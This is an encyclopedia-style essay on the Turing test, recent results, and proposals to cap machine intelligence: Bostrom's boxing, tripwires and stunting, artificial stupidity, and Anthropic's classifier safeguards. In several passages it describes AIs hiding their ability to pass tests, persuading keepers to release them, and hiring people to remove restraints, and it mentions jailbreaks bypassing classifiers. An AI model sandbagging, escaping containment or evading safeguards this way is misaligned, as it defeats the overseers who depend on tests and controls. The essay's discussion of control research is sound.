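# The Turing test and the idea of an inhibitor on machine intelligence

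## The Turing test and Turing's remarks on machines outgrowing us

In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with a machine and another person, and has to work out which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to deserve discussion. An inhibitor on machine intelligence, in the ordinary sense of the word, is any deliberate limit on how capable a machine may become or how fast its capability may grow. A developer might impose one on its own system, or a government might impose one on all systems.

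Human ability is an obvious limit for an inhibitor on machine intelligence, and the Turing test is the best-known procedure for comparing a machine with a person. A machine can also do better on the test by holding back, because arithmetic faster and more accurate than any person's would give it away unless its designers disguised it. Turing said on the radio in 1951 that he expected machines to overtake people, but he did not propose to stop them.

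### The imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a parlour game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though claiming to be the woman doesn't help her, since the man can claim the same. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by tone of voice. Turing then replaces the man with a machine.

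Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often when a machine took one player's place as in the game between a man and a woman. Success therefore depends on comparing two error rates, and he set no numerical threshold for it. Later in the paper he restated the question with a man as the other player, which is closer to the version researchers run today, in which a judge has to choose between one machine and one human witness. If the machine's imitation were perfect, the judge would be right half the time.

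The interrogator may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum with five-digit numbers and a chess endgame. The interrogator may not see or touch the witnesses or ask for a practical demonstration, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities sharply from physical ones and saw no reason to penalise a machine for, say, doing badly in a beauty competition.

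Turing conceded that the test might be biased against the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but fail because it thinks so differently from a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if someone can build a machine that plays the game well. A good performance therefore counts in the machine's favour, but a bad one is very weak evidence that it can't think. To the separate objection that perfect arithmetic would expose the machine, he replied that its programmers would have it make deliberate mistakes.

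Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes of questions. He defined storage capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of states a machine can be in, a quantity now measured in bits. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6, while the Manchester computer of the day had a capacity of about 165,000. The computers in Turing's prediction would have about six thousand times the Manchester machine's storage, or about 125 megabytes.

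*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the game, points out that the five minutes and the 70 per cent, which people often quote as the pass mark, belong to Turing's prediction and not to his criterion. The difference matters because a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time is still doing much better than chance. Turing himself seems to have kept the two apart. In his radio discussion with Braithwaite, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he described a variant in which the machine would have to fool a considerable proportion of a jury, and he predicted that success was about a hundred years away.

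### Test results

Programmers tried for decades to build a program that could pass the Turing test, but none succeeded until large language models, which learn the statistical patterns of a vast body of text and produce replies a word or part of a word at a time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen posted *Large language models pass the Turing test* in 2025, and a peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, followed in May 2026.

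They ran two randomised experiments and fixed the design and analysis in advance. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then had to say which was the person. The human participants were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and outside volunteers. The 2025 paper covered four systems: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that served as a baseline. In some runs the researchers told the two stronger models to play a particular human character, and in others they told them only to pass as human.

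| System | Judges took the machine for the human | Judges identified the human correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | 79% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 in character as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual person, and with LLaMa in character they did no better than guessing. Both results meet Turing's criterion. The runs without a character do not, but GPT-4.5 and LLaMa still meet his forecast in those runs because judges were right less than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4o meets neither, since judges correctly identified it 79 per cent of the time. The forecast came true about a quarter of a century late, and on much bigger machines than Turing had in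 mind. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times his figure of 10^9 bits.

Much of GPT-4.5's success depended on the character it was told to play, a young, introverted person who spends too much time online. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (2026) objects that the pass may rest on conversational style and not on general intelligence. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, adds that the instruction worked partly by inducing humanlike mistakes. This does little to show that the test was unfair, since Turing's machine was to be "programmed for playing the game" and the man in the original version also knowingly plays a part. It is a stronger objection to treating the win rate as a measure of ability, because GPT-4.5's rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent when only the instructions changed.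 In the 2026 version, Jones and Bergen report that three systems reached at least 50 per cent, and they themselves say that the results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish. The organisers had expected the language and local culture to trip the model up, but neither did. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. Subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the number of games gives a ratio of 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The model met the standard for passing that the researchers had registered beforehand. The sample is small, and with a standard deviation of 0.97, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.36. This range rules out easy detection but not a modest edge for patient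 Finnish judges.

*Who are you?* describes an earlier and far larger game that gave a weaker result in the same direction. More than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a language model playing a character, and then guessed which it was. They were right in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of the games against a bot. Players could not compare a person and a machine side by side, as the judge can under Turing's rules, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Jones and Bergen.

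Results change with the judge or the medium. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) used language models as judges, giving them pairs of dialogues and asking them to pick the one in which both speakers were human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 78 per cent of pairs and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 in about 76 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The transcripts evidently still contain traces of their origin that another machine can detect.

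Human judges do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly classified 73 per cent of spoken dialogues overall and about 84 per cent of those between a human and a machine. Nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent on the same material, and the best reached 63 per cent. Turing excluded the voice from his game, and this result suggests that the exclusion still favours the machine.

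*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) also criticises the scope of the classical test, arguing that it captures only a small part of how people talk, and proposes a test in which several people and several machines converse together. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on three language tasks (captioning images, associating words, conversing) and three visual tasks (estimating colours, detecting objects, predicting where someone will look). They put the results before 1,916 human judges in about 72,000 trials. They describe the gap as "narrowing", so one remains on this wider set of tasks. The evidence best supports a fairly specific claim, that a well-instructed model can pass for a person with ordinary human judges in a few minutes of typed conversation.

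### What Turing said in 1951

Turing's best-known remark about controlling machines comes from *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on 15 May 1951 on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow radio service. Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found that no recording survives, although the BBC's transcript does. King's College, Cambridge, holds the annotated typescript.

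Most of Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* argues that a suitably programmed computer could deserve to be called a brain. Near the end, he turned to what he called the irrational objections, meaning that many people simply dislike the idea. He granted that it had unpleasant features. A machine that thinks might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" He added that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He accepted the off switch only for the sake of argument, and neither recommended it nor discussed whether it would work.

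Turing compared the danger of machines outgrowing us with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us. He said people don't worry about these animals because we have lived alongside them for so long without their becoming much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause for anxiety.

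Turing went on to say that speakers on this subject usually finish by consoling the audience with some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He declined to do so because he believed that "no such bounds can be set". He meant natural limits on what a machine could do, and he did not discuss artificial ones. The only restraint he hoped for in the talk was that nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human shape, which he thought would have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers.

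He went further in Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. He thought that once machines started to think, it would probably not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

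*Erewhon*, the book Turing cited, is an 1872 satirical novel about an imaginary country. Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* recalls that the country's inhabitants had banned all advanced machinery before it could overtake them. Turing took from the novel the prospect of machines in control but did not discuss the ban, which is a drastic inhibitor. He predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, and thought they were probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

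Scholars disagree about how seriously to take these remarks. Jack Copeland, who edited a major collection of Turing's papers, dismissed the visions of machines in control as comic-strip stuff. Diane Proudfoot reads them as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Turing's tone partly supports both readings. His 1950 paper had already listed a "Heads in the Sand" objection, the view that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He thought people who held this view needed consoling more than refuting, and suggested they look for consolation in the transmigration of souls. On either reading, the texts contain a prediction and a good deal of teasing, but no proposal to limit how intelligent machines may become.

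### Good's argument, and what machines are made to improve with

Turing did not explain how machines that think would quickly outstrip us. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, offered an explanation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines, so it would design a better one. Good called the rapid growth that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

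In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better system, which then does the same. The process need not be fast or run without human engineers, and it could slow to a halt if each improvement proved harder to find than the last. If the gains compound quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion. Turing described an early version of the idea in 1950, when he wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programmes and might modify them after observing the results of its own behaviour. He thought both were possible in the near future.

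In his radio talk, Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain is like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer is short of paper and does not know what to put on it, just as the programmer is short of storage and does not know the right programme. A more complicated brain would need a bigger computer and a more complicated programme, but not a more complicated computer.

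Today's developers talk less about storage than about compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. This total is often confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOPS), because the abbreviations are similar.

Training a model and running it use compute differently. A model consists largely of parameters, which are adjustable numbers. In training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When someone runs the trained model, the parameters normally stay the same, and the computer only calculates an answer from the new input.

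A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running the model costs about 2 × N for each token. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of the LLaMa model in the Turing test experiments, and suppose that its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14, so the training run costs as much calculation as some 90 billion answers.

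Training takes an enormous amount of compute before the model is of any use, while each use afterwards takes little. A limit on training compute would act before a more capable model exists, but anyone who already had a trained model could still run as many copies as their hardware allows. Turing's power switch acts later, on a machine that is already running.

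## What it means to limit a machine's intelligence

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an international agency called the Turing Registry, whose agents are the Turing Police, monitors artificial intelligences. According to the study-guide publisher LitCharts, it makes sure they don't grow too powerful or self-aware. Every AI in the novel has built-in restraints that keep it from getting smarter, and the agency destroys any AI that starts working out how to improve itself.

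An AI called Wintermute recruits a hacker, Case, to help remove its restraints and join it to another AI, Neuromancer. Three Turing agents arrest Case, but the plan succeeds, and the combined AI erases the agency's records. The restraints kept Wintermute from freeing itself but not from hiring people to do it. A novel isn't evidence about real machines, but Gibson's arrangement is more complete than Turing's off switch because it includes both a limit inside the machine and an outside authority that checks whether the limit still holds.

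AI researchers usually write about capability control, containment or compute caps rather than "inhibitors". An inhibitor has to be deliberate, so the term excludes accidents such as a chip shortage, even though a shortage can slow progress as much as a law can. It also excludes rules about a machine's use that don't affect what the machine can do, although that boundary is much harder to draw.

### Kinds of inhibitor

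A level limit sets a ceiling on capability, while a rate limit slows its growth without setting one. Suppose a single number, K, measured capability. A level limit would keep K below some maximum forever. A rate limit would require only that

K(t) ≤ K₀ + r × t

where K₀ is the capability at the start, r the largest gain allowed per year and t the number of years. A machine that starts at 100 and may gain 10 points a year can reach 150 after five years and 200 after ten. The limit gives people time to prepare for a more capable machine, but it doesn't prevent one.

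In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than any person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a way to enforce either kind of limit. Developers would test a system regularly and shut it down at a warning sign. John Danaher's 2014 article on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives examples of such signs. Shutting the system down when it nears some threshold of ability enforces a level limit, and shutting it down when it improves too quickly at a particular skill enforces a rate limit.

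Measuring intelligence with a single number, K, is a large assumption. *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on AI ethics*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the encyclopedia's criticism that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, as if all intelligent agents could be ranked in a single order. One reply in the discussion is that physical fitness also has several dimensions. One person sprints better and another jumps higher, but, on this view, these abilities are correlated closely enough that we can say roughly how fit someone is.

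That answer is reasonable for people, but it may not apply to machines, whose abilities need not go together in the same way. In *Risks and mitigation strategies*, Stuart Armstrong found it unclear whether "human level intelligence" means anything for an AI, since its mind may be completely alien to ours.

An inhibitor confined to one field doesn't need an overall score. *Bounded AI might be viable*, another LessWrong post, proposes a separate bound for each dimension of capability, so that a system has enough of the abilities people want but lacks the dangerous ones. Under this proposal, an ability is dangerous if, combined with the abilities people want, it would give the system unbounded and unstoppable influence. This makes the designer's job harder, because abilities must also be checked in combination. Twenty abilities form 190 pairs, in addition to many larger groups.

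An inhibitor can be internal or external to a system. A developer can build in a limit by giving a machine little memory. Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes an external limit, in which an international agency agrees on computation ceilings that are legally binding in signatory countries. The hardware reports to the agency how much computation it performs. An internal limit stays with the machine until somebody alters it. An external limit can cover every developer at once, but only if the authority knows where the machines are.

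Finally, some proposals leave a machine's intelligence alone and limit only its knowledge and its control over other things. A developer might let a highly intelligent machine learn only about peptide chemistry, cut it off from the internet, or let it give advice but not act on it. Such limits are easier to specify than a ceiling on intelligence, but a sufficiently intelligent machine may be able to work out information its developers withheld.

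### Bostrom's methods of control

Bostrom treats the control of a very intelligent machine as a principal-agent problem, which is what economists call the trouble that arises when one party acts for another. In Danaher's example, someone hires an agent to look for a house but can't tell how many houses the agent visited, and the agent wants the fee more than the perfect house. Engineers who build an AI would be in the buyer's position, but their agent might be far more intelligent than they are.

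Bostrom divides the possible remedies into capability control, which restricts what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The descriptions below follow *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016).

| Family | Method | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Containing the system physically, or limiting the information that goes in and out |
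| Capability control | Incentives | Making the system depend on rewards that people control |
| Capability control | Stunting | Running the system on inferior hardware or with inferior data |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Shutting the system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Programming in ethical principles, such as Asimov's laws of robotics |
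| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teaching the system to act within certain constraints |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Giving the system a procedure for choosing better moral rules |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Starting from a mind that is already benign, such as a human brain |

Most of the capability-control methods do not reduce a machine's intelligence. A boxed system might be kept in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, because it might otherwise send signals by moving electrons in its own processor. Its only link to the world might be a teletype on which it can answer yes or no. This channel is similar to the one Turing's interrogator uses to question a machine without seeing what it is, but it is meant to keep the machine from doing harm. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, since a clever machine might persuade the person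 at the other end to let it out.

The incentive method depends on the machine calculating correctly. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to obtain secret strings of numbers, or tokens, which its owners hand over one at a time. Each token gives it 99 per cent of the utility it could still gain, utility being the quantity it tries to maximise. The AI runs at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token if it misbehaves, and a risk below 1 per cent if it behaves well.

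If R is the utility still available, an AI that behaves well expects more than 0.99 × 0.99R, or 0.9801R, from the next token alone. If losing that token means losing all the later ones too, an AI that misbehaves can expect at most 0.98R. Behaving well is therefore the better choice, though the guaranteed margin is only 0.0001R. Bostrom doubts that the scheme would be safe, because the AI might distrust the people who hold the tokens, or fear a change of regime, and take dangerous precautions.

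Besides testing ability, as described earlier, tripwires might detect attempts to break out of the box or suspicious changes in how the system represents its goals. Only the ability tests are inhibitors on intelligence, and several AI companies now use a version of them. Bostrom thought tripwires were useful during development, especially alongside other methods. He also expected that an advanced AI might find a way around them, and that developers might lose patience if tripwires kept interrupting their work.

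### Stunting and its costs

Stunting is the method in Bostrom's list that most directly limits intelligence. Developers restrict the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. They might run it on slow hardware, which reduces how much reasoning it can do in an hour, or give it a small memory, which reduces how much it can consider at once. They might also withhold data, which restricts what it can learn.

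Bostrom first objects that stunting makes a system less useful and that the right amount is hard to find. Too much leaves just another piece of dumb software, while an AI that is stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome its handicaps and make itself more intelligent. Data deprivation has a similar weakness, because facts that look narrow to us may imply a good deal about other subjects. A powerful mind might also learn much by pure deduction.

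An online reading group on the book ran into the same difficulty in *Superintelligence 13*. One participant suggested a blacklist of forbidden subjects, including structured programming languages, so that the AI could never learn to rewrite itself. The discussion also raised the objection that understanding structure is probably an essential part of general intelligence. An AI with no access to its own code might also build a stronger mind in the memory where it keeps its data.

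Even so, the dilemma doesn't rule out a useful level of intelligence between dumb software and a dangerous machine. People get a great deal of use from systems that can't improve themselves without human help. Bostrom's objection is strongest when the same ability makes a system valuable and lets it escape its limits, as may well be true of programming and research.

His other objection is that if a developer stunts its AI enough to make it safe, some other system will still set off an intelligence explosion, perhaps a little later. *Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's post on capability control, likewise notes that such control seems only to stall a superintelligence, and that an unconstrained AI could overtake a controlled one. This is a serious objection to one developer limiting itself while others carry on. It is much weaker against a limit that covers every developer, though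 somebody would have to enforce that limit. A delay may also be worth having if people use the time well.

For these reasons Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary supplement to motivation selection. Developers must have either kind of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might be powerful enough to resist any new restriction. Limits can protect developers while they are still learning what a system's goals are. But if the limits later fail and those goals are bad, developers will have no way left to stop the system.

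Alfonseca and colleagues make the broader claim that perfect containment is impossible in principle. Their argument uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first and then harms people if and only if the first stops. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

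The proof rules out a perfect judge of every possible program, but not a cautious rule that allows only programs somebody has shown to be safe. Such a rule would ban some harmless programs. The theorem also assumes a machine that can imitate any computer with unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed memory has only finitely many states, so an observer could in principle run it until it stopped or repeated a state, though for a large machine this would take far too long to be practical. Stunting a system therefore takes it outside the strict terms of the proof, and this practical difficulty is a better reason for doubt than the theorem.

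### Inability, refusal, concealment and restricted access

There are at least four possible reasons why a machine doesn't produce an answer. Only one of them, inability, means that the machine lacks the intelligence or knowledge for the task, but an observer may easily conclude that it can't answer.

| Explanation | Does the machine have the ability? | What prevents the result | What would remove the obstacle |
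|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | No | A lack of skill, knowledge or computing power | More training, data or hardware |
| Refusal | Yes | Training or a filter that blocks the request | A way round the safeguards |
| Concealment | Yes | Performance that is secretly below the machine's best | A test that brings out its best |
| Restricted access | Yes | A rule about who may use the machine | Permission, or a way to evade the rule |

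A strong chess program set to beginner level might look only one or two moves ahead. It then misses the better moves and is unable to find them while the setting lasts. It might instead work out the best move and play a worse one, in which case its ability is intact. An opponent who sees only the moves may not be able to tell which design is in use. The player who chose the setting isn't deceived in either case, and can restore the program's full strength in a moment. Easy reversal is ideal for a game setting, but a serious inhibitor would have to be much harder to undo.

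The second design becomes concealment if the opponent doesn't know about it. Turing's example is a machine that its programmers have designed to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. A participant in *Superintelligence 13* worried about an AI that would do this without being programmed to, and so seem too stupid to worry anyone. A test of ability would then give a reassuring result even though the machine was already over the limit.

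A slow machine is a harder case. Another participant suggested running an AI a hundred times more slowly than a human brain while developers tested it. Work that takes a person a week would then take the machine nearly two years. This does inhibit the machine, since it can do less in any given time. But if it reasons better than any human, it may eventually solve problems that no human could, so slowness alone doesn't keep it at human level. Moving the machine to hardware a hundred times faster would also remove the limit without improving its reasoning.

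Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a recent example of refusal. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 had classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for potentially dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When a classifier detected one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

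In Anthropic's tests with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. The same model could hack as Mythos 5, so those scores alone don show whether the model is capable of hacking. The tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outside testers who made such attempts found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

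Refusal also has a version of the stunting dilemma. A classifier that blocks more requests stops more of the dangerous ones but makes the model less useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately chose a wide safety margin, which meant the classifiers also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Unlike with stunting, the company can adjust the margin, or remove it for trusted users, without retraining the model.

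Three days after the release, the US government added a restriction on access when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of both models to all destinations and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. At a later hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, confirmed that other agencies had not conducted a review and said that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

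Anthropic says the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the researchers had bypassed a refusal without accessing the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

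The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", but the restrictions cut off users' access without changing the model's abilities.

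The order was therefore not an inhibitor on Fable 5's intelligence. It could have slowed the development of later models, because it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a developer may take longer to build its next model if some of its researchers can't use its best one. The controls lasted only 18 days, which was too short to show whether they had this effect.

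## Holding a machine to human level by design

Turing expected a machine playing his game to get some sums wrong on purpose, so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. In a sample exchange in his 1950 paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the witness answers 105621 instead of 105721. Forgetting to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds produces this answer, so the error looks human in a way that a random number would not. Turing noted that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. To imitate human arithmetic well, a programmer therefore has to know which mistakes people make as well as how often they make them.

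In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) turn this trick into a safety proposal. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. They argue that people are less likely to lose control of an AI whose abilities can't exceed ours by several orders of magnitude. Such a safety measure has to weaken the ability itself, unlike Turing's trick, which leaves the machine able to do the sum.

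### Contest chatbots and game characters

According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, ran from 1991 to 2019. *Human-Computer Conversation* explains that the rules controlled typing speeds so programs would not give themselves away by typing too fast. Programmers added typing errors and often gave the program an excuse for its mistakes. The 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English and convinced 33 per cent of its judges.

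These programs had little ability to hide. A.L.I.C.E., which won the prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004, picked its replies from a long list of canned answers and did no reasoning. Trazzi and Yampolskiy count such tricks as artificial stupidity, but a character who excuses ignorance covers up a lack of ability. An inhibitor has a purpose only when a machine has too much ability, which is what Turing's deliberate mistakes cover up. Shieber (1994) was scathing about the first contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, arguing that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

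Turing's game contains a ceiling of sorts, since judges would take a perfect imitation for the human only 50 per cent of the time. By this logic, as *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* points out, a machine should never outperform the humans, so GPT-4.5's 73 per cent was an imperfect imitation. Judges could tell the machine and the person apart more often than chance would allow, but they mistook the machine for the person. But this ceiling limits only how human a machine should seem, so a program could meet it while hiding any amount of ability.

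Video-game designers have a more practical reason to hold machines back, since a computer-controlled enemy with perfect aim is no fun. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite the game programmer Lars Lidén, who advised that enemies should miss with their first shot to show the player where the attack is coming from, and suggested that only two of the dozens of enemies on screen should really attack at a time. In Game Developer's *Intelligent Mistakes*, Mick West, a co-founder of the studio Neversoft, says that the computer has to lose on purpose to make the game fun. Chess programs also sometimes blunder deliberately, according to The Strong National Museum of Play.

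West also considered a simpler method, letting the program calculate less. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Believable Stupidity In Game AI*, he warns that a chess program with too little computation makes mistakes so stupid that no human would make them. This is also a problem for the safety proposal, because less computation makes a machine weaker without giving it a person's mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

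### Matching the machine to the brain

Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general rather than narrow abilities, that is no more capable than an average person. They estimate what the brain can do and then suggest limits on the machine's hardware. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter version for the journal *Patterns*, keeps most of these limits.

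| Resource | Human figure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | 10^10 to 10^15 bits | Much less than the brain, perhaps 10^7 bits |
| Working memory | About 7 items | Two or three pointers of 64 bits each |
| Memory access | No clear estimate | Slower retrieval than a person's |
| Processing | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | Artificial delays that depend on the content |
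| Operations | At most 10^17 per second | No more than a person, with restrictions on the algorithms too |
| Clock speed | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | No figure; better measurements or a more brain-like design |

The storage estimate comes from counting synapses, the connections between neurons. The 2018 paper assumes about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 potential synapses each. If each synapse stores one bit, the brain can hold 5 × 10^14 bits, and the paper allows for up to 10^15. It acknowledges that neuroscientists don't know exactly how synapses encode information. A single synapse may store several bits, and synapses are not completely independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

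Working memory is far smaller than long-term memory. The psychologist George Miller found that people can hold only seven items in mind at once, give or take two. Trazzi and Yampolskiy combine this with a model by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, in which a long tape represents long-term memory and a short tape represents working memory. In their machine, the short tape would hold two or three pointers, each the address of something on the long tape. They don't explain why they chose two or three instead of about seven.

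For processing, the 2018 paper suggests copying Hick's law, a finding about how long people take to choose:

T = a + b × H

Here T is the time taken, a and b are constants, and H is the entropy of the options, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When n options are equally likely, H is log₂ n, so two options give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. Each doubling of the number of options adds the same delay. A machine built this way would slow down on complicated choices, as people do.

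Estimates of the brain's speed vary so widely that a cap based on them could cripple the machine or barely limit it. The roboticist Hans Moravec's figure is 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second, while Bostrom's upper estimate is 10^17 operations. The 2018 paper gives Moravec's figure as 100 MIPS, apparently by mistake, since the 2020 version has 100 million.

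The LLaMa model from the Turing test experiments needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, counting two for each parameter. If one instruction counts as one operation, a limit set at Bostrom's figure would let it produce about 120,000 tokens a second. Moravec's would allow about 120, which is still much faster than any person can type. The mistaken figure of 100 MIPS would allow one token every two and a quarter hours.

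Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise that matching the brain's number of operations may not hold an AI to human level. The brain evolved for particular tasks and may not use its operations efficiently, so an AI with a better design might do more with the same number. They conclude that designers would also have to restrict the AI's algorithms and structure. Clock speed is also hard to match. A 2 GHz processor runs ten million times faster than a neuron at its peak rate, but the brain does far more in parallel. They therefore reject a clock of about 10 Hz, because a conventional computer running that slowly might not show human-level intelligence in real time.

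The hardware limits are meant mainly to prevent what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, a mind like ours that works much faster. He also describes quality superintelligence, which is vastly smarter than a human mind, and collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds together far outperform any existing one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a machine with human-level speed could still be superintelligent in quality. Limits on a single machine also don't stop anyone from running thousands of such machines together.

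### The ten-gigabyte limit

Trazzi and Yampolskiy are most definite about storage, writing that "allowing more than 10 Gb of storage capacity is unsafe". Their reason is that the compressed text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 12 Gb and grows by about 1 Gb a year. They say that a machine with a permanent offline copy would be qualitatively superintelligent, because it would have direct access to all human knowledge. (The 2020 version says, more modestly, the most complete encyclopedia of human knowledge.)

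By their own figures, a 12 Gb encyclopedia doesn't fit into 10 Gb of storage. The argument is also weak because someone who carries Wikipedia on a phone can look up many facts but isn't vastly smarter than other people.

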